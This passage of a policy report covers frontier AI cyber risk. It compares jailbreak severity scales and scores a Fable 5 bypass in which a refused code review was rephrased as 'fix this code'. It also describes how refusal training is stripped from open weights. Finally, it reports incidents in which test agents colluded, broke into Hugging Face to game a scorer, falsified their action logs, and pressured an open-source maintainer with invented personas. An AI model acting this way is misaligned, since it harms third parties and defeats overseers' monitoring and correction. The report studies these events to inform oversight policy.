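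Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The Amazon report and the government's evaluation are still secret, so outsiders can't tell either. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, said extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as adding, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

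## How serious must a safeguard failure be before a government steps in?

A government that suspended a model whenever someone found a jailbreak would have to suspend nearly every model. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers to report flaws in AI systems, had eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 on file while the model was still offline. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such counts, and the number doesn't measure how much any of them would help an attacker.

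Better engineering won't eliminate safeguard failures. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The proof doesn't establish how long it takes to find a prompt that gets through, which varies enormously. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a test that subjected four frontier models to the same attacks and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. A rule based only on whether a jailbreak exists would treat all four models alike as soon as someone broke the two strongest.

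A government that waits for proven harm may act too late. Criminals already use jailbreaks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions Russian groups that have used them for cyberattacks. The victim of an attack sees encrypted files or missing data, not the prompts behind them, so tracing the attack to a particular model could take weeks. By then the jailbreak may have spread.

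A better trigger for government intervention would be an estimate of what a jailbreak lets attackers do. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that developers had no agreed standard for which findings to fix first, and governments had none for when to act.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic started drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

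| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
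| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to get from the technique to an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level.

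Anthropic distinguishes capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, from ease of weaponization, which concerns skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak could produce excellent exploits but work only for an expert in prompting. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if one answer revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it more dangerous. The rule keeps a company from calculating a high score and then justifying a lower level, but the company can still assign low scores on the four axes.

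Adding the scores can rank a well-known jailbreak that provides little extra capability above one that gives expert-level help but takes specialists months to find. That ranking may sometimes be right, since thousands of people could use the well-known jailbreak, but an official deciding whether to suspend a model would probably worry more about the one that gives expert-level help.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It gives the example of a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government would want action well before that point.

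### How the same answer can fall from severe to harmless

In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before the flaw became public would have scored high on capability gain. The same answer today scores zero on capability gain and is rated CJS-0, because other tools can now do the same.

A score should therefore include the date it was assigned. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the general point that an ability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A suspension that was reasonable when officials ordered it could become pointless within months as other models catch up.

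However, a falling score doesn't mean the world is getting safer. If five companies all release models that people can jailbreak into writing the same exploit, each jailbreak adds almost nothing to the other four and scores close to zero. Attackers are still better off than before any of the models came out. The CJS scale measures how much difference one jailbreak makes, which is right for deciding whether to suspend one model but a poor guide to the total danger.

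### CNAS's scale and its ladder of responses

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single question, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the answers are, and whether people could already get them elsewhere.
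- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a public post.

The CJS scale has no separate axis for depth. One would have helped describe the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked much better on single questions than on long tasks.

CNAS wants the government's response to get stronger and faster as the risk rises. Its four measures for the model itself increase in severity, and each has a rough equivalent in the Fable 5 case.

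| Response | Equivalent in the Fable 5 case |
|---|---|
| Patch the jailbreak | The new classifier that Anthropic trained in June |
| Correct the safeguards more broadly | A wider safety margin |
| Limit access to users with verified identities | Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations from 26 June |
| Cut off public access | The suspension |

The government can also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which works even if attackers switch to another model.

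CNAS doesn't specify which scores call for which response, so two officials could give a failure the same score on every axis and still disagree about what to do. The third response also has to be prepared in advance, because developers can't build a good identity check quickly.

CNAS proposes a permanent process for producing the assessments, run by the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models and decide when it was safe to publish. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

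### Scoring the Amazon report

The most detailed public account of the technique is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic. The researchers asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues", and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Such a script can also show how to trigger the flaw, which may explain why Anthropic describes one result as a demonstration of an exploit.

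Based on the published facts, the jailbreak added no capability. Some of the flaws were already public, as Log4Shell is today, and weaker models matched Fable 5 on both the flaws and the demonstration. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0, which ends the scoring.

The other axes are still worth working through, because they would matter if the zero were wrong.

| Axis | Score on the published facts | What remains uncertain |
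|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (CJS), unlocks (CNAS) | Zero; low | Whether more work with the technique would have produced Mythos-level help |
| Breadth (CJS), universality (CNAS) | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task | Whether it worked on other offensive tasks |
| Depth (CNAS) | Low to medium: people linked the steps | Whether the model could have done the whole job by itself |
| Ease of weaponization (CJS) | Low to medium: a simple prompt, then manual work | How many attempts and how much skill the manual work took |
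| Discoverability (CJS), diffusion (CNAS) | Unclear on 12 June; high by 15 June | Whether other companies had found the same technique |

The oddest result is for discoverability, where the technique could earn either a zero or the highest score. It was confidential on 12 June, which supports a zero. But "fix this code" is such an ordinary request from a programmer that the technique was effectively public, which supports the highest score. Moussouris removed the ambiguity by publishing the prompt within three days.

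It is also unclear what other companies had found. CNAS refers to reports that several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5, while Axios says only that at least five others called officials. If those companies had found the same technique independently, it was easy to discover, but they may have called only to pass on their concerns.

Moussouris predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour, and she meant this as a reason to leave Fable 5 alone. Under the CJS rules, though, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise a score. That reason no longer applied once Anthropic had its new classifier.

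On CNAS's axes, the failure warranted a patch at most. The government went straight to the most severe response, and the dispute ended with a patch and a set of promises from Anthropic. Officials would presumably answer that the technique gave access to dangerous abilities. If they were right, the score for capability gain would rise from zero to near the top, and the other axes would start to matter. Most of the disagreement about severity is therefore about that one score, and the evidence that officials could have used to support a higher one is still secret.

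### Scoring a universal jailbreak

For contrast, suppose someone posts a block of text on a public forum, and anyone who pastes it before a request can get Fable 5 to do whatever Mythos 5 can do in a cyberattack. Fable 5 would then find flaws, write exploits, build ransomware and carry out long operations with little supervision.

This jailbreak gets the highest score on all four CJS axes, which makes it a CJS-4. The capability gain is large because Mythos 5 finishes exploits far more reliably than Opus 4.8. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same rating to one of its own examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

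The hacking jailbreak gets CNAS's highest scores for depth, unlocks and diffusion, but only a middle score for universality, because it works in a single domain. Universality alone is a poor guide to danger, since a prompt that also unlocked forbidden sexual content would score higher without being more useful for hacking.

Cutting off public access would be justified here if Anthropic couldn't block the jailbreak text within hours. But if AISI had found the same jailbreak after months of work and told only Anthropic, discoverability would fall to zero. Anthropic would probably have time to repair the safeguards while the model stayed online, and a public suspension could make things worse by alerting attackers that a jailbreak existed.

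Responses to real jailbreaks haven't followed this logic. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked even on long tasks, and OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards. GPT-5.5 is less capable than Mythos 5, so its jailbreak offered a smaller gain than the hypothetical one. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak still seems to have been much more serious than what the public knows of the Amazon report.

### Who decides what attackers could already do?

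The score for capability gain depends on which other tools are used for comparison, so whoever chooses them has a lot of influence over the result. In June, Anthropic chose eight models. The selection looks fair because it included a small, cheap model and a Chinese open-weight one, but another company could search for the one rival model that made a jailbreak of its own model look harmless.

A comparison of two models' capabilities should use success rates and costs, particularly for long tasks where a model has to succeed many times. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both sometimes succeed in writing exploits, so counting any success as a match would put the capability gain at zero. But at the success rates in that test, an attacker would need about 11 attempts on average to get an exploit from Opus 4.8 and only slightly more than one from Mythos 5, assuming that attempts are independent.

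An older scale avoids the problem by leaving out the baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects the technique works on + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In the scoring system's example, a technique affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95. The score is useful for ranking techniques, but it is higher when a technique works on many companies' models, and that is when suspending one model does the least good.

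A moving baseline also rewards carelessness. When a company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, it lowers the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks.

CNAS proposes that government testers make the comparison. CAISI would do this better than any single company because it has access to many companies' models. It would need to publish at least which models it compared and how often each one succeeded. Otherwise, outsiders would have to trust its baseline, as they now have to trust Anthropic's.

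### Should a company grade its own failures?

A developer knows its model best and can usually start testing a reported jailbreak the same day, but it loses money if the failure is scored as severe. Resilient Cyber compares a scale owned by AI companies to one that software vendors maintain for their own flaws, and recommends giving the work to an independent standards group. The objection is sound, even though Resilient Cyber's author helped found one of the candidates, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* similarly describes Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry, though it agrees that the reported jailbreak was minor at most.

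The government can also have an interest in how a failure is scored. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the June order, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. An administration in a dispute with a company may have a reason to score its failures too high, just as the company has a reason to score them too low. The rule that assessors can only raise a score protects against scores that are too low but not against inflated ones, because an official can always say that the scale underestimates the risk.

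The best arrangement is probably for the developer and a government tester to score each axis separately and publish any difference, leaving out the details of the technique. In June, this would have quickly shown that they disagreed about capability gain, and a test could then have focused on that question.

Even a fair severity score can be misused. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random, and the US government has stopped using those scores to set its agencies' repair deadlines. The scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system can access. A jailbroken customer service chatbot, for example, is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers. These omissions matter most to businesses that use AI. A government deciding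 about a hosted model has to consider all of the model's users, but it should still ask whether anyone is using the jailbreak.

### When nobody knows how far a jailbreak reaches

Both scales work best after testing is finished, but a government may have to decide before testing starts. On 12 June, officials had a report showing that one technique worked on some tasks, but nobody had established the technique's limits.

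A single number hides this uncertainty. It would be more honest to give a range, from what the testers actually achieved to what the model can do without safeguards. For the Amazon report, that range ran from CJS-0 to somewhere near CJS-4. The administration seems to have acted on the upper end. An official told Axios that the government wanted to review anything at Mythos level or above. Treating the worst case as possible made sense at first, but the same reasoning would apply to any bypass of a Mythos-class model, however trivial.

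CNAS's process has an advantage over a scale that starts from the jailbreak as reported, because testing variants of the technique narrows the range. Sometimes the missing test is simple. For example, asking Opus 4.8 the single questions that AISI got Fable 5 to answer would give a good first estimate of that jailbreak's capability gain.

The draft CJS rules could make early caution hard to undo, because they don't allow the final level to be lower than the initial one. Under a literal reading, a jailbreak that officials rated critical on the first day would stay critical even after tests showed it was harmless. The Log4Shell example suggests that Anthropic doesn't intend this, since the rating there falls when the facts change. A later version should state explicitly that the level can be recalculated in light of new evidence.

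### The industry's revision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to give developers a common way to measure how serious a bypass of their cybersecurity safeguards is. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but says it couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

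The new framework scores a safeguard failure from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating, which should keep a well-known but nearly useless trick from being rated high.

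The forum's definitions are more precise than Anthropic's in places. A jailbreak scores 3 for scope if it works, without being redesigned, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. It scores 3 for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. A zero means that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with the problem, and the forum stresses that it doesn't mean the problem is harmless. The Amazon report would still score zero for capability gain on the published facts.

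The forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Resilient Cyber's preferred alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, had reached version 0.8 by the summer. It covers many kinds of AI flaw besides jailbreaks, and its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency and the large AI companies. In September, Anthropic was already using the term "critical severity" from its own scale. The administration's testing framework was still confidential in the autumn, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it set a severity level at which the government would act.

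## Which security risks does neither approach reach?

After the Amazon report, Anthropic could retrain Fable 5's classifier and the Commerce Department could get the model switched off. Both responses depend on a company running the model for outside customers. They aren't available once people have downloaded a model, and they do little about agents that a developer is still testing privately. They are also less effective against attackers who use someone else's account.

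### Why safeguards don't survive a download

A downloaded copy of a model keeps little protection beyond its training to refuse harmful requests. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

The most important example so far is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai trained specifically to find software flaws and released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

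*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when the request claimed to be part of an authorised exercise. It complied every time after "abliteration", an edit to the weights that weakens a model's tendency to refuse. On two of three sets of harmful requests, abliteration cut the refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same.

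Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers found much the same. The security company Irregular ran the official, unedited version of GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios, and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, also refused nothing when the nonprofit SaferAI gave it offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks.

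Several developers published edited versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. An order to Z.ai wouldn't bind those developers or the people who had saved a copy.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of the lag range from about two to seven months, partly because they measure different abilities and partly because they start counting at different times.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability by finding the first public closed model that matched an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

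Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months as of October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that figure, which come from an index by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

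| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber tests | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

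The two figures for GLM-5.3 conflict less than they seem. Epoch AI measured the lag as of October, but the weights had been public since about the end of August, so the lag at release was closer to five months on Epoch AI's own index. The lag at release better indicates how long defenders have to prepare, though a later measurement shows how much of an advantage users of closed models still have.

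Open-weight models do worst on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, though this was the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. On narrower tasks, open-weight models can do as well as closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli company A Security, which planted flaws in purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models, so it doesn't show that the two are ahead of the whole frontier.

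Some of the best scores may also overstate these models' abilities. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, which uses known flaws. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code and found that the model's memory of code from training had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. But memory can't explain all of the model's successes, because Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unreported browser flaws.

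It's hard to predict whether the gap will shrink or grow. AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how it could widen to about nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips and closed models have become harder to distil.

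### How long does a restriction keep a capability scarce?

Restricting a hosted model can keep an ability scarce only until people can download a model that has it. That period of scarcity begins when the first model with the ability appears, even if officials act later.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from the public. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts, and GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410. The restriction therefore kept this level of skill scarce for a little under five months.

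A similar estimate is possible for Fable 5, though only for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released 148 days after Fable 5's launch, and by then the model was already ahead of Fable 5 on Raschka's measure. The 18 days of export controls covered about an eighth of that period. Even a permanent suspension would have kept Fable-level ability from the public for less than five months, and rival companies' closed models would probably have made it available sooner.

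Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded in June that limiting these abilities to well-meaning users was no longer possible. That seems right in the long run, but a few months can greatly help defenders who already have the stronger model. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

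However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't show yet. Still, there now seem to be too few people to write, check and ship repairs, and a longer head start would help only if that work sped up.

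The amount of harm that follows when such a model spreads is also disputed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. By 30 October, after a run of serious flaw disclosures that people called "Black October", he still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

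Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In one demonstration he discusses, a criminal would still have needed people to visit a malicious website. But a quiet month is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to adopt a tool and victims may not notice a theft for weeks. October is ambiguous too, because a flood of disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do.

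### What can be done about open weights?

The best opportunity to act comes before the weights are published. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its security controls and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Project Glasswing took the same approach on a much longer schedule. Two weeks is enough time to warn people but rarely enough to repair much software. The test results also suggest that the added safeguard work achieved little.

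Anthropic wants governments to independently test future models of this kind. That could work well where a government has authority over the developer, but the US government can't compel Z.ai to submit a model. Moonshot filtered its training data, but this removed only a small part of the skill. AISI thinks several such measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that none guarantees safety.

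Defenders benefit from open weights too. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and no foreign government can suspend it. The price is also low, for attackers as well as defenders. AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though the Claude model got further.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

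In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The test began on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

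Nobody had told the agents to attack a company. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to fool the program that would score their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those active on the message board at its height quickly joined in.

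The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems. They also tampered with records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified steps, all on a small scale. This is worrying because investigators depend on such records to find out what an agent did.

The three investigators, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment from the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's planned repairs.

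In the two weeks before the test, the administration influenced which customers could use GPT-5.6. That review covered outside access, so it did not protect Hugging Face from agents inside OpenAI. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Two weeks later, agents being tested by AISI, a government tester, targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI was running seven models on simulated networks, with 122 attempts in all. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions, all unsanctioned, in ten of those attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

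In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

These actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the attempts weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

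The usual safeguards could not have stopped any of this, because AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers for the test. It had also given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its enclosure and that the public can't get the models in this configuration. It could not say for certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

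AISI shut everything down within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, and AISI's general security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic.

### Why the law misses internal use

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product regulation, which is based on the assumptions that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from customers using the product. Neither assumption holds for models that companies use internally, and when a company changes such a model, there is no launch to trigger a new assessment.

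The EU's AI Act can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. A test like OpenAI's is a borderline case for that exemption. Laws in California and New York explicitly cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Their quarterly summaries are also far too infrequent for an attack that took less than a week, so the authorities would have to rely on incident reports filed after the damage was done.

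The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let regulators ask for a company's code and weights, but only after they had identified the company.

The June export order applied within Anthropic, but it restricted people only by nationality, so an American engineer there could have kept running any number of agents on Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reports that an earlier pause, announced on 18 August, halted some of the company's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

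This kind of stop differs from both a safeguard against users and a suspension order. The danger was in OpenAI's own work on the models, so OpenAI stopped that work, and it didn't need to establish that a product was unsafe for customers. A government would have struggled to do the same because it would first have had to learn about the problem from OpenAI.

*Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes the company then made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster than the hour AISI needed, but the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and at AISI the agents had three days before anyone noticed.

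OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume. A company closer to running out of money, or further behind its rivals, might have carried on and told nobody. The pause is evidence that a developer can stop at moderate cost, but it gives little assurance that the next developer in that position will stop.

### Can better containment solve the problem?

Some of the fixes take little effort. Impossible tasks played a part in both July incidents. OpenAI's agents had received them by accident, and a misconfigured prompt had led some of AISI's agents to believe there was no legitimate solution. AISI now checks that its tasks have one. It is also adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and its staff must justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

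Tighter containment makes a test less realistic, though. An attacker's agent would have internet access, so an evaluation without it may underestimate what the model can do. AISI is trying to keep most of the realism by controlling which parts of the internet an agent can reach.

Containment also leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged. Some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Developers will also have to train models not to use a stranger's computer to finish a task, which they don't yet know how to do reliably.

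### Resold, stolen and hijacked access

Trusted access and account bans work only if the developer knows who is sending a request. An attacker can buy access from a reseller, take over an employee's account, or steal the model's weights.

The damage depends on what the attacker gets. Someone who buys access to a Fable 5 account still faces its classifiers, so the reseller has defeated little more than the identity checks. A stolen Mythos login is worse because it may come without the cyber blocks, and unauthorised outsiders reached the Mythos preview in April. Stolen weights would be worst, since the thief would have a frontier model that nobody could monitor or switch off. A suspension order can cut off resold and stolen accounts only by cutting off all other users as well.

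On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not otherwise new. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

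The NCSC's account is the most useful evidence on which models attackers use, because it describes two ways around developers' safeguards, buying resold access and using open models. But it doesn't include how many attacks used each. The split matters a great deal for policy, because better identity checks and account closures by developers could reduce the problem if most attackers buy resold access, but would do almost nothing if most use open models. The timing and targets given in the FBI's warning aren't enough to show which is more common.

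The rise began shortly after GLM-5.3 became available for download, which is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause. Several closed models also came out in September, criminals may have got better at using older models, and investigators had started looking harder for signs of AI.

Other figures also point to more attacks but don't show which tools the attackers used. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

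The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October fits neither of the NCSC's routes. The attackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. An attacker who takes over a tool inside a company gains the permissions the company gave that tool. The attacker's requests may look to classifiers like ordinary ones from a paying customer.

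### Basic security

The NCSC says that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is encouraging because such protection works whichever model the attacker uses and however they got it. But the finding probably overstates the share of all attacks that good practice would prevent, since investigators are most likely to miss the most skilful ones.

After its own incident, AISI gave organisations much the same advice. It recommends that they make their boards responsible for security, sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, require suppliers to meet the government-backed Cyber Essentials standard, and take care when accepting code from outsiders. A maintainer who took such care stopped the worst attempt by AISI's agents.

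AI is weakening the protection users get from installing updates promptly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 took fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Even careful users had no update to install during that interval. Only the software's maker can shorten it, by shipping a fix as soon as the code becomes public.

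## When is it better to act before release, after it, or both?

Economists studied the timing of safety rules long before there were any for AI. Most of their work compares safety regulation, which sets the precautions a company must take, with liability, which makes the company pay for harm afterwards. Much of their reasoning also applies to suspension orders, which fit neither category.

### Shavell's four conditions

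In the best-known comparison, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the legal economist Steven Shavell argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well for risks that a company understands better than officials do, because the company chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. It works badly when the harm could exceed the company's assets. A firm worth $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $1 billion one, since it would lose everything in either case.

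Liability also deters companies less when victims can't tell who harmed them. The standard correction, which Shavell describes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), is to raise damages. If a company has to pay in only one case out of ten, damages need to be ten times the harm, but that makes it more likely that the company can't pay.

Liability tends to cost less to run than inspection, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to check safe companies too. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

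For serious cyberattacks, two of the conditions point clearly towards regulation. The damage from an attack on a power grid could exceed what even a large developer can pay, and victims often can't trace an attack to a particular model. Knowledge is divided between the developer, which knows its model, and security agencies, which know more about the attackers. Running costs matter less than usual because few companies build frontier models, and inspecting them all would cost little compared with one bad attack.

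Liability looks much better for ordinary accidents. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows whose agent it was and the developer can afford to pay.

### Why the two can work better together

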